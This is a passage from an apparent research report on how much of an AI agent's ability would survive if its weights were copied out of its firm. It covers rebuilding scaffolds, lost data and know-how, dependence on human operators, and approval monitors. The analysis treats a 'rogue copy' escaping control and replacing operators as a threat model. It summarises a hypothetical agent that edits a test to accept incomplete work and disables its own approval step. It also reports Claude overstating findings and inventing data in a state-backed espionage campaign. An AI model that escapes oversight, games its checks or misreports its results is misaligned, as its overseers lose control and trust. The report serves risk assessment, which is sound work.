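Over 13 sets of tasks, gpt-5-mini averaged 66.2 with scaffolds that Opus built and 60.1 with the best human-designed alternative. The gains ranged from under 2 points on faults in Django, a large software project, to 12.5 on problems involving the numerical library NumPy. However, the human designs were general prompting methods, such as asking the model to reason step by step, and were much simpler than a product like Claude Code. When gpt-5-mini designed the scaffolds itself, it failed to beat the human designs in most domains.

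*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) found larger effects on narrower tasks. The researchers asked several models to build scaffolds that would help GPT-5.4-mini answer questions about what people know or want, such as whether someone realises that an object has moved. Each builder had 195 questions with answers to practise on, and the researchers then tested its scaffold on 3,900. GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy rose from 0.488 without a scaffold to 0.763 with one.

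| Scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini | Accuracy | Share of accuracy with human-designed scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.488 | 52% |
| Built by GPT-5.4-mini itself (average) | 0.681 | 73% |
| Built by GPT-5.5 (average) | 0.875 | 93% |
| Best single result | 0.912 | 97% |
| Human-designed | 0.939 | 100% |

A model that builds its own scaffold is the closest match to an agent that has lost one. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy was 0.451 lower unaided than in the human-designed scaffold, and it recovered 0.193 of that gap, or about 43%, with a scaffold it built itself. A scaffold built for it by GPT-5.5 recovered 86%.

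These tests used questions, however, rather than long tasks in which an agent has to act. Some of the gain also came from giving the model less to do. In one set of questions, the right answer depended mostly on whether a character had seen something happen, so builders could write rules that answered many of them with little reasoning by the model. On another set, which offered two choices, GPT-5.4-mini's unaided accuracy was 0.412, worse than guessing. It may have lost marks for badly formatted answers as well as for bad reasoning, and all its new scaffolds enforced the answer format.

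The stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash gained less, rising from 0.761 to 0.871 on average. On two of the four question sets, the new scaffolds made it slightly worse.

*Evo-Bench* (2026) tests tasks closer to an agent's work, including searching for information and office tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 38.0 overall with a simple loop and 48.4 after improving its own scaffold, so it reached 79% of its later score with the simple loop alone. Changes by another model, Qwen3.7-Max, raised GLM-5.2's overall score to 42.7 but cut its score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9. A new scaffold therefore needs testing on each kind of work it will be used for.

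### Learning to do without a scaffold

A model would not need a replacement scaffold if it could learn to do the scaffold's work itself. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (October 2026), Gai, Block and Risteski investigated when this is possible. They ran small models in scaffolds that searched for solutions, some by backtracking after mistakes. They then trained models of the same size on records of those searches and tested them without a scaffold. On matching brackets and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the trained models never did as well as the original model in its scaffold. More data and longer training did not close the gap, but using larger models did.

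The same thing happened in competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights. The largest scaffold had the model write 64 solutions to each problem and merge them four at a time until one was left, which took 85 calls. The model solved 43.6% of the problems this way, compared with about 31% in a single attempt. After training on records of these runs, it solved about 36% in a single attempt, so the share of its scaffolded score that it kept without the scaffold rose from about 71% to 83%. A model with 4 billion weights closed the rest of the gap.

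Gai and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why training might fail. Their example is the task of deciding whether any route leads from one junction to another on a map of one-way streets. With the scaffold, the model only has to say whether a street runs directly from one given junction to another. The scaffold lists the junctions it has reached and keeps asking until it finds the destination or runs out of streets. This takes at most N² questions for N junctions. Without the scaffold, the model has to answer from the whole map at once. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers of calculation, however large the map is. Gai and colleagues prove that such a model must get some maps wrong if it can write only a little reasoning first.

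The proof depends on a conjecture (NL ⊄ TC⁰) that most specialists believe but nobody has proved. Roughly, the conjecture is that circuits with a fixed number of layers cannot solve some problems that need very little memory. The proof also applies only when the amount of reasoning grows with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million characters, that might mean 20 tokens, but current models often write thousands. In one of the paper's experiments, a small model learned to work through 20-step arithmetic problems. When it had learned to write out only a few of the steps, it did far worse without its scaffold than with it, but when it wrote out 19 or 20, it did just as well without it.

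So developers can probably move some of a scaffold's work into the weights by training larger models or letting them reason for longer, and a copy of those weights would keep the benefit. Where that fails, the model may still be able to write the scaffold itself. The search in the street-map example is a short program, and GPT-5.5 wrote a similar one for the maze in m0r0.

### What the builders started with

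The models that built these scaffolds were already running in a scaffold. Qian and colleagues' builders worked in Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, and Astra wrote its maze programs from inside PRO-LONG. A copied model would need hardware and a first agent loop before it could build a scaffold. That loop can be very simple, as mini-SWE-agent shows with only about 200 lines of code. The model could then use the loop to build a better scaffold.

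The builders also had a way to tell whether their changes worked. The games showed which level the agent had reached, and the other studies supplied practice tasks with known answers or automatic tests. Hao and colleagues found that a scaffold based only on a description of the domain, with no practice, did very badly everywhere except in mathematics. Practice did not have to be expensive. An earlier automatic method, ADAS, had spent about $500 to produce one scaffold from 20 tasks, but in Hao and colleagues' own comparison, ReCreate cost 36% to 82% less than ADAS.

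An agent that changes its own scaffold can make this feedback unreliable. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, then gives a new tool more access, and finally turns off the approval step for that tool. The agent's measured success could rise while its work got worse, and it might not find out until someone else relied on the results.

People did much of the remaining work. Researchers designed PRO-LONG, chose the practice tasks and set up the computers the agents ran on. ReCreate changed instructions and tools but not the infrastructure beneath them, because adapting that takes heavy engineering. Gertler and colleagues also describe an OpenAI team whose agents wrote all of the roughly one million lines in a product. Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked the tools and structure they needed.

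ARC Prize notes that the games' rules and goals are fixed, which makes the games easier to master than a firm's work in one important way. A model that has simulated a maze correctly can rely on the simulation until the level ends, but a simulation of a company's customers would be much harder to check and would soon go out of date.

A criminal group with stolen weights could probably provide most of what these researchers did, including engineers and test tasks. A copy of the model running without human help would have the best chance of rebuilding its scaffold for work that gives quick, automatic feedback, such as programming.

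## Proprietary data and unwritten know-how

An agent copied outside the firm and given a new scaffold can search files again, but it may no longer have the files it used to search. It may also have lost access to colleagues who knew things that were never written down.

### Records, live feeds and know-how

Much of what a firm knows is in records such as code, contracts, tests and old emails. These are files, so a departing agent loses only the ones that nobody copied. Copies go out of date at different speeds. A saved price list is wrong as soon as a price changes, while a test of how to round fractions of a cent may stay correct for years. An agent without copies would have to find public substitutes or write its own.

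A live feed supplies information that keeps changing, such as today's orders or current share prices. An agent loses the feed when its access ends, and can replace it only if someone else supplies the same information. In *BankerToolBench*, agents can query a market-data service, a database of company filings and a source of company profiles. The filings are public, and a newcomer could pay for market data as banks do. But nobody sells a feed of a particular company's customer payments. An agent that had used such a feed to spot fraud would need another company willing to share its own.

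Most of the firm's unwritten know-how was always with the people around the agent. The tasks in *BankerToolBench* spell out conventions of the industry and the firm in more detail than a banker with some job experience might need. A departing agent loses the colleagues who could explain such conventions or notice when it had ignored one. At a new firm, it would have to ask people or learn by trial and error.

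Firms now record some of the knowledge Hayek and Polanyi would have expected to stay in people's heads. They keep chat threads and meeting transcripts, so a remark a manager might once have made in a corridor may now be in a file that someone can copy. These archives still have gaps, because people seldom write down what everyone on the team already knows.

### What leaves with the weights

If a model's weights are copied outside the firm, the copy keeps knowledge the model learned from the firm's training data. Suppose a payments company trained a model on ten years of support tickets. A copy would keep some sense of which complaints point to which faults and might repeat a few tickets word for word, but it could not reproduce the whole archive. The weights would not contain tickets that the agent had only looked up at work.

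Firms have a good reason to have a model look up their data instead of training it on that data. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that training a model separately for each field is expensive and makes it less general. Many firms also use a model run by its developer. A copy stolen from the developer would contain nothing from those firms' tickets unless the developer had trained the model on them.

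Some of what an agent leaves behind would be useless elsewhere, such as the name of the function that issues charges at one company. Losing that name doesn't hurt the agent's work at a second company, though it does have to learn what the second company calls its own function. But a good method for spotting stolen cards would work at almost any payments company, and an agent that lost it would do worse at all of them. A low retained share in the first week at a new firm may therefore come mostly from unfamiliarity, which would slow down any newcomer.

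### Public and private code

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much it matters whether code is familiar. It includes 731 programming tasks from 11 open-source projects and 276 from the private code of 18 startups. Models may have seen the public code in training but are unlikely to have seen the startups' code.

GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. The agents probably had fewer turns for the commercial tasks, which may explain part of the gap. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page, the public runs allowed 250 turns with no limit on cost, whereas the paper describes a maximum of 50 turns.

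Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* shows a smaller gap in a comparison that seems to use the tighter limits for both sets. That comparison supplies the first two rows of the table. The other commercial scores come from Morph (2026), a company that sells access to models. Morph copied the scores from Scale's leaderboard in September. The four models with those scores all used mini-SWE-agent on both sets.

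| Model | Public code | Commercial code | Commercial as share of public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 91% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 84% |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 73% |

Each commercial score has a margin of error of about 4 to 6 points, so the gaps for the two Claude models could be due to chance. But all six models did worse on the commercial code, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

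Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap. The startups' tasks could be harder, and some public scores may be too high because an agent can sometimes find the original fix. Morph describes a user's report that Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the answer in the project's stored history on 21 of 100 tasks. Newer models solve nearly all of the repaired public tasks. Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on them, but Morph found no commercial score for that model.

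In both sets, the agent received the code, a working computer and a list of requirements written by people. The commercial score is therefore closer to what an agent might achieve at a new firm that gives it the records it needs. If the table is a fair guide, the agent would keep most of its ability at such a firm.

Leaving might raise an agent's success rate. Suppose GPT-5.4 worked for one of the startups and solved 43.4% of its tasks. If it left to repair open-source software, it might solve 59.1%, an apparent retained share of 136%. The increase would come from easier or more familiar work rather than better programming, and it would not help anyone who depended on the startup's own product.

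### Procedures written by people and by models

Many firms write down how to do a job and give the instructions to their agents. A "skill" is a folder of these instructions, sometimes with programs, templates or reference material, which the agent can open when it needs them for a task. Li and colleagues tested how much skills help on 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Each of 18 combinations of model and scaffold tried every task three times with skills and three times without, and automatic tests marked the results.

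With skills written by people, agents' average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Without those skills, they therefore achieved 67% of the success rate they had with them. In one network intrusion detection task, the success rate rose from zero to 81.5%. The average gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, probably because models learn more about programming in training.

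The average probably overstates how much skills help with ordinary work, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Even so, skills lowered success on 13 of the 87 tasks, for example by recommending an unnecessarily complicated method. The most comprehensive skills added only 0.7 points on average, compared with about 20 for compact or standard-length ones.

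An agent that left its skills behind might try to write new ones. Li and colleagues tested this by having three of the agents write their own skills before each task, with no other skills available.

| Agent | No skills | Skills it wrote itself | Skills written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

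All three models did worse with skills they had written themselves than with none. Some of the time, the model had confidently written something wrong. In other cases it never opened what it had written, or writing the skills used up effort it needed for the task. So the low scores do not mean that everything the models wrote was bad.

Self-written skills did less harm in an earlier version of the test. They lowered the average by only 1.3 points, while human-written skills raised it by 16.2, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills. The two versions are hard to compare because the instructions or skills for some tasks changed between them, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes. Neither version showed a benefit from skills that agents wrote without practice. Hao and colleagues had found the same problem with scaffolds, which did badly in most fields when a model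 designed them from a description alone.

A rogue copy could use skills that others have already written. Li and colleagues counted about two million in public collections and from companies, and typical instructions were only about 1,200 tokens long. The test's contributors also drew on public sources or earlier experience, so the knowledge behind much of the 16.6-point gain was not secret. A firm's own procedures would be harder to find, but anyone who could copy files could copy these in seconds.

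### Descriptions of a codebase

Firms also write files, often called AGENTS.md, that describe a codebase to an agent. Such a file might list the main directories, the command that runs the tests, and the preferred coding style. More than 60,000 open-source projects have one.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They collected 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written such files. Four agents tried each task with the developers' file, with a file written by the agent's own model, and with no file. The agents also tried 300 tasks from well-known projects, where only model-written files were available.

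The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21; if the files had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in five). Model-written files lowered it by 2 points on the same projects and by 0.5 on the well-known ones, which could also be chance. The developers' files did significantly better than the models' files. Using a stronger model to write the file did not consistently improve the success rate.

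The agents did follow the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched more files, and model-written files raised the cost by 20% to 23%. An overview of the code did not help them find the right file sooner. However, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which such files made Codex agents more efficient.

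AGENTS.md files and skills contain different knowledge, so these results are consistent with the large gains from skills. An agent can work out most of what an overview contains from the code, but it can't learn the accepted way to analyse a laboratory measurement by searching a directory. Without its AGENTS.md file, an agent would probably do almost as well on the tasks in this study, as long as it still had the code.

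But the study measured only whether the finished code passed tests. A reviewer might reject working code because it ignored a house rule explained in the file. Gloaguen and colleagues also studied only Python, which models know well, and gave the agents unusually detailed task descriptions. The same file might matter more with an obscure language or a vague request.

### A whole project's documents

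Office work often depends on facts scattered across many documents. AA-Briefcase tests agents on four invented projects in areas such as data science, banking operations and corporate strategy. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), the projects contain nearly 2,000 files, with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages. Many of the files contradict one another. In each of the 91 tasks, the agent must produce something a company might need, such as a financial model or a board presentation, and graders check it against a list of requirements.

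At launch in June, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the requirements. Weaker models often missed relevant files or produced nothing usable, while stronger models more often overlooked a requirement, sometimes one that appeared only in a source file. Newer models have since overtaken Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, but the leaderboard's Elo ratings compare models with one another, so they do not show how many tasks the newer models complete in full.

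The documents caused only part of the difficulty. The stronger models failed about 45% of the requirements that they could satisfy from the request alone, and about 60% of those that needed five or more files. If the two groups of requirements were otherwise equally hard, having to combine many files raised the failure rate by about 15 percentage points.

A thief who copied a firm's whole archive along with the weights could therefore expect the agent to make many mistakes, but it would have made many of them inside the firm too. The retained share compares performance outside the firm with performance inside it, so an agent that already used the firm's documents poorly might retain a large share of a low score. To measure how much the agent depends on the documents, researchers would have to run the same tasks with some documents removed, which AA-Briefcase does not do.

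### The cost of reading and of finding out

Reading records is cheap. A million lines of code, at ten tokens a line, is 10 million tokens. Morph gives $4 per million tokens as the price of text sent to Claude Opus 5.5, so one reading would cost:

1,000,000 lines × 10 tokens × $4 ÷ 1,000,000 = $40

A hundred readings would cost $4,000, and so would a single reading of 100 million lines. That is a small expense for a criminal group, but not for an agent that has $32 a week left over from writing blog posts.

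A context window of a million tokens holds only a tenth of the smaller codebase, so the agent would have to take notes or search the code again for each task. Current agents do both routinely, so if someone has copied the code, working through it is unlikely to delay an agent's recovery for long.

Finding out what nobody recorded takes longer. Suppose an unwritten exception applies to one invoice in 200 at a new firm. After n invoices, the chance that the agent has not yet come across it is:

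chance of not having met it = (1 − 1/200)ⁿ

If an exception applies to one invoice in 200 on average, the chance that an agent has not yet seen it is 37% after 200 invoices and 5% after 600. An agent might process 600 invoices in an afternoon, but only if the firm has that many and lets the agent handle them. Even then, it would learn about the exception only if someone pointed out its mistake. Running more copies would not help if there were no more invoices to process.

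Asking someone would usually be faster, but an agent first has to notice that it lacks information. Scale Labs' HiL-Bench measures whether agents notice such gaps and ask useful questions. The best model on its leaderboard scored 79.67 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.32, so even strong models could improve. A rogue copy would also need someone willing to answer.

### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this kind of learning is the main thing models lack. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes spending more than a hundred hours trying to build small tools for producing his podcast. He argues that it is hard to get humanlike labour from a model because it does not keep improving as an employee would, and he disagrees with people who blame cautious managers for how little large companies have changed their work. He compares working with a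 model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about what went wrong.

A later essay, *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), describes companies that build practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. People do not need to rehearse every program they might use at work. Patel argues that this advance training would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job by themselves. If they can't, he thinks AI with the full range of human abilities is not close.

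The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is less pessimistic in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, where he writes that once the technology is ready and he has worked out how to make an AI do something, the job is done. An employer has to train each new employee, but can give every copy of a model the same working instructions. Notes may be a good way to give a thousand agents the correct tax rule, even if they are a bad way to teach one student the saxophone.

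Agents already keep notes of this kind. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes files such as AGENTS.md as an agent's long-term memory because they save developers from explaining the same rules in every session. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenClaw saves a transcript of each session as a file and that OpenHands can read instruction files written for several other products. An agent's notes could therefore move with it to a different scaffold, and anyone who could copy the weights might be able to copy the notes too.

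The 2026 evidence on whether such memory works is mixed. In Fox and colleagues' NetHack experiment, agents that kept a log of their earlier games did clearly better after five games than agents without one. Human-written skills also helped models succeed much more often, without changing any weights. These results support Mowshowitz. But models did worse with skills they wrote themselves, and model-written descriptions of code did not help, which is closer to what Patel would expect.

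Experience may explain the difference. In NetHack, the agent could search a complete log after it failed, whereas in the skills test it wrote its instructions before trying the task. Current agents may be able to learn from a complete record of their attempts, especially when a score shows how well they did, but still be poor at predicting what they will need to know. The saxophone student has a teacher who can hear the mistakes, but an agent in a firm may get no such feedback for weeks.

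If Patel is right, an agent has less to lose by leaving than an experienced employee does. It has learned little on the job, so most of its ability is in the weights and would leave with them. But it would be slow to learn how the next workplace operates. Better memory would speed up that learning, but an agent whose notes stayed behind would lose more. If developers find a way to store what models learn at work in their weights, anyone who copied the weights would get that experience too.

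## How much the work depends on human operators

An agent that left the firm with all its notes would still lose the people who gave it work and checked its results. It would have to manage without them or find replacements.

### Four jobs that operators do

Operators choose an agent's goals, correct its errors, approve its steps, and act for it where the law or a physical task requires a person. One engineer might do all four jobs in an afternoon, but some would be much easier to fill with a replacement than others. A simple test for each job is whether someone could hire a stranger to do it.

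In the billing repair, choosing the goal means deciding that the double charge deserves attention before, say, a slow invoice page. An outsider who didn't know the customers might choose badly. Any careful programmer could notice and correct some errors, such as new code that rounds yen to two decimal places. Approving the change may take only a few seconds, but the firm has to trust the person who does it. If the repair requires a signed form for the bank, someone with the authority to sign it must do so.

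### How often people step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Assuming an eight-hour workday, that is nearly 25 hours of agent running time for each day a person works. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. The figure measures only time, so six hours an agent spends on a dead end count as much as six hours on a useful experiment.

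OpenAI also found that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would probably have taken a person four to eight hours. It used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that these tasks "required" an intervention, but OpenAI wrote only that they "involved" one. A researcher might suggest a faster method to an agent that would have finished anyway, so OpenAI's figure doesn't measure how many interventions were necessary. Suppose agents succeed at 60 of 100 tasks and people intervene in 33 of those 60. If every intervention was necessary, the agents would have succeeded at 27 alone, for a retained share of 45%. If only 11 were necessary, they would have succeeded at 49, or 82%.

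Leaving out uncertain outcomes could make agents look more independent than they are, because open-ended research often has no clear result and may be where people give the most guidance. The count of interventions also excludes help given before the work began, since a researcher had to think of each task and ask for it. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and that high-level planning is a minimal fraction of what its agents write.

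Agents now provide some of the help that people used to give one another. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. An agent that left OpenAI might not need those colleagues' help much, because another copy of the model could probably do the same troubleshooting.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rates its AI research and development work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above; at AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. None of the measured work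 was at AL5.

Anthropic based these ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. The ratings describe how the company organises its work and don't measure how well that work would go without people. A task can count as led by Claude whether its supervisor prevented a serious failure or only read the final summary.

*When AI Builds AI*, published in January by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that evidence on this subject came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking other figures, including the share of AI research spending that goes to capital. A rise in that share might mean that companies were replacing researchers' labour with computing power. But the most direct way to measure dependence on operators is to remove them and test how well the AI works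 without them.

### A research project without a supervisor

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came close to doing this. They chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, and gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credits for experiments, and web access. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work.

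The authors clearly rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. One author thought the experiments "bizarre", and the other objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

The agents did much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one found out why four rented machines kept crashing and fixed the problem. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators what they expected. Nine of the eleven who answered this question predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors, but people had to repair only one fault, a bug in the scaffold. People also supplied credentials, set up the repository, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft.

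The agents lacked judgement about when to persist and when to start again. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, weak tests, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their AI reviewers, including another agent that saw only the finished paper, raised many of the same objections as the authors but mixed them with minor ones. The agents usually responded by adding caveats, though they needed a new approach.

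Few strangers could have reviewed these papers as well as people who had spent months on the same questions, but some of the advice the agents needed was less specialised. Any experienced researcher could have told them that their datasets were too small and that they still had time and money for better ones. Kirgis and colleagues did not test the agents with such an adviser, so their experiment can't show how much of the failure that would have prevented.

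Two papers are also a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The scaffold is unlikely to explain the result, because GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems when it tried one of the questions in Codex.

Newer models may be better at managing their time. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 matched or surpassed human baselines on tasks such as training a model. The model started its main training run within 44 minutes and planned the rest around the deadline. But these tasks had a graded score, and the model could check its progress with a similar measure. The two research questions had no such score, so the agents had to judge for themselves whether they were making progress.

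### Choosing goals and making plans

Models have become better at choosing the next step once a project is under way. In a comparison from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, summarised by gentic.news, the company's best model and a person each picked the next step in a research session. The model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But each session already had a subject, and choosing which subjects to research is a larger decision.

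A copied agent may not need anyone from its old firm to choose its goals. Criminals who stole the weights would have their own goals, and an agent that left by itself might already have one. For a goal such as earning money, a hired consultant could suggest which services would sell. A consultant would be less useful for deciding which of a particular firm's problems to solve first, since that depends on unwritten knowledge of its customers and staff.

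Once someone has chosen a goal, an agent may still need help working out how to reach it. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,150 tasks in a simulated workplace, covering areas such as customer service, human resources and IT support. In one task, an agent has to attach a help article to a customer's case and email the customer a proposed solution. A written policy requires the label "suggested" for articles found by automated search. The customer's address isn't in the case record, so the agent has to follow a link from the case to a contact and then to a user account. The agent in the example used the wrong label and never found the address.

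The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 37.4% of the tasks. Malay and colleagues then gave several models a step-by-step plan for tasks in three of the hardest areas. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Area | No plan | Plan by the model | Plan by a person | Retained share without a person's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 16.7% | 27.4% | 55.7% | 30% |
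| IT support | 17.6% | 22.2% | 33.3% | 53% |
| Human resources | 21.6% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 38% |

Plans written by people raised the success rates of three weaker models by 14 to 35 percentage points, while plans written by Sonnet raised them by only 5 to 13. With a person's plan, a model with just 4 billion weights did about as well as much larger ones. This suggests the models could carry out most of the steps but often failed to work out which steps the task required.

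The gains probably overstate what an ordinary operator contributes. The people who wrote the plans also carried out the tasks in the same simulated system, so their plans could include details they learned while doing them, such as where to find the customer's address. An operator at a real firm usually gives instructions before anyone has done the work.

The planners also had no experience with the company, because it was fictional. Turing, a data firm, had recruited more than 160 contributors to the project, including specialists in the more technical areas. They could plan the work because the company's policies were written down, and reviewers checked that the tasks needed no outside knowledge. So an agent's new operators could probably hire people to write useful plans, as long as the work followed written rules.

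Newer models may need these plans less. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), a more recent model passed 52.8% of the tasks in *EnterpriseOps-Gym* without human plans. However, the paper used 625 tasks and corrected some of them, which raised scores by about 4 to 5 points, so the result can't show how much of the gap between model and human plans has closed.

### The arithmetic of correction

Small errors add up over a long task, so catching even some of them can make a large difference. If every step has to succeed and errors are independent, then:

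chance of completing the task = (chance of completing one step)^(number of steps)

With ten steps and a 95% chance of completing each, the agent completes the whole task 60% of the time. If a person catches and fixes half of the errors, each step succeeds 97.5% of the time and the whole task 78% of the time. Without the person, the agent's retained share is 60/78, or 77%. The same calculation gives very different results for longer tasks and more reliable agents:

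| Success per step | Steps | Alone | With half the errors fixed | Retained share alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 60% | 78% | 77% |
| 95% | 50 | 8% | 28% | 27% |
| 99% | 10 | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| 99% | 50 | 61% | 78% | 78% |

On this model, agents depend more on correction as their tasks get longer and less as they become more reliable. If developers use more reliable agents mainly for longer tasks, the two effects could roughly cancel out. For example, an agent with 99% reliability per step has almost the same retained share over 50 steps as one with 95% reliability per step has over ten.

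Real errors don't follow the formula closely. In Malay and colleagues' tests, the commercial models completed about 35% of tasks that took a person four steps and a little under 20% of those that took 16. If errors were independent, a 35% success rate on four steps would imply only 1.5% on 16. This may be partly because an agent's success often depends on one thing, such as whether it notices the policy that governs the task. If so, a person might rescue a long task with a single remark, without watching every step.

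The formula also leaves out errors that the agent finds for itself. In programming, an agent may learn as much from a failed test as from a colleague. Copies of the model could also check one another's work, although they may all miss the same errors. Finding an error is only useful if the agent then responds sensibly, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study often failed to do so even after a good review.

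A new operator with the right training could catch many errors, but would miss those that break an unwritten rule, and would need time to learn what mistakes the agent tends to make. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, suggests that OpenAI's researchers may have a head start over other users of the same model because they have already learned how to assign tasks and manage interventions. An agent might therefore benefit from keeping an experienced operator, much as the stock analysts benefited from moving with their teammates.

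### Approving steps

Waiting for approval can slow an agent down. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the constraint as Claude writes more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code and the world*. The article describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, which gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time left unchanged + share of time sped up ÷ how much faster it becomes)

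Suppose writing code takes 80% of the time and human review takes 20%. If an agent writes ten times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10), or about 3.6 times as fast. Without the review, it would be 12.5 times as fast. An agent that escaped its firm's control would not have to wait for reviewers, so it could work faster but let more mistakes through.

Firms already leave much of this checking to software. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Mint reports that a monitor screened every action before an agent took it and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions that month. A separate system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 records a week, of which about 50 reached a person. The agents could hardly have relied on so few human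 reviews to do their ordinary work well, though engineers also supervised many of them.

Human approval matters more when an agent doesn't recognise that it should stop. Malay and colleagues included 30 tasks that were impossible or against the rules, and the best model declined them without doing damage only 53.9% of the time. Inside a firm, a person might refuse the request or undo the change, but an agent working outside might offend a customer or break a host's rules before anyone warned it.

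A 2025 spying campaign shows that outside operators may need to spend little time on approvals. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The company estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort.

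Human operators chose the targets, reviewed Claude's reports and decided whether it should go further. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and an operator needed only two to ten minutes to review the results and approve the next stage. AI News reports four to six such decisions per campaign. The operators also had to check Claude's claims, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data.

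These operators did not work for Anthropic, so the people who direct an agent need not come from its developer. But they were well-funded professionals, and a random stranger could not have replaced them. They may also have mattered more than the time they spent suggests, since a few minutes spent choosing a target can determine whether hours of later work are worth anything. The percentages are Anthropic's own estimates, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign, but cybersecurity critics* reports that some security specialists were sceptical of them.

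### Signatures and physical work

Some steps need a person, however capable the agent is. A bank may require a passport before it opens an account, a contract needs a party that the law recognises, and someone has to replace a broken disk. An agent can avoid some of these steps by choosing work done entirely online, but it then gives up the income from other work.

Physical jobs are probably the easiest to give to a stranger. A technician can replace a disk by following instructions, without knowing what the computer is for. That visit might take an hour, but an agent that had to run its own data center would need staff every day.

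Jobs that require a legal signature are harder to fill because the signer takes on a risk. An accountant who certifies a firm's books can lose their licence if the books are false, so a careful accountant will ask who the client is and where the money came from. Someone less careful might sign for a fee, but the account or contract would then be in that person's name, and they could keep the money, close the account or go to the police.

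## Permissions, accounts and computing power

Whoever signs for an agent's bank account can close it. Someone else also grants the agent its other accounts and the computers it runs on, and can take them back.

### Access that someone else can withdraw

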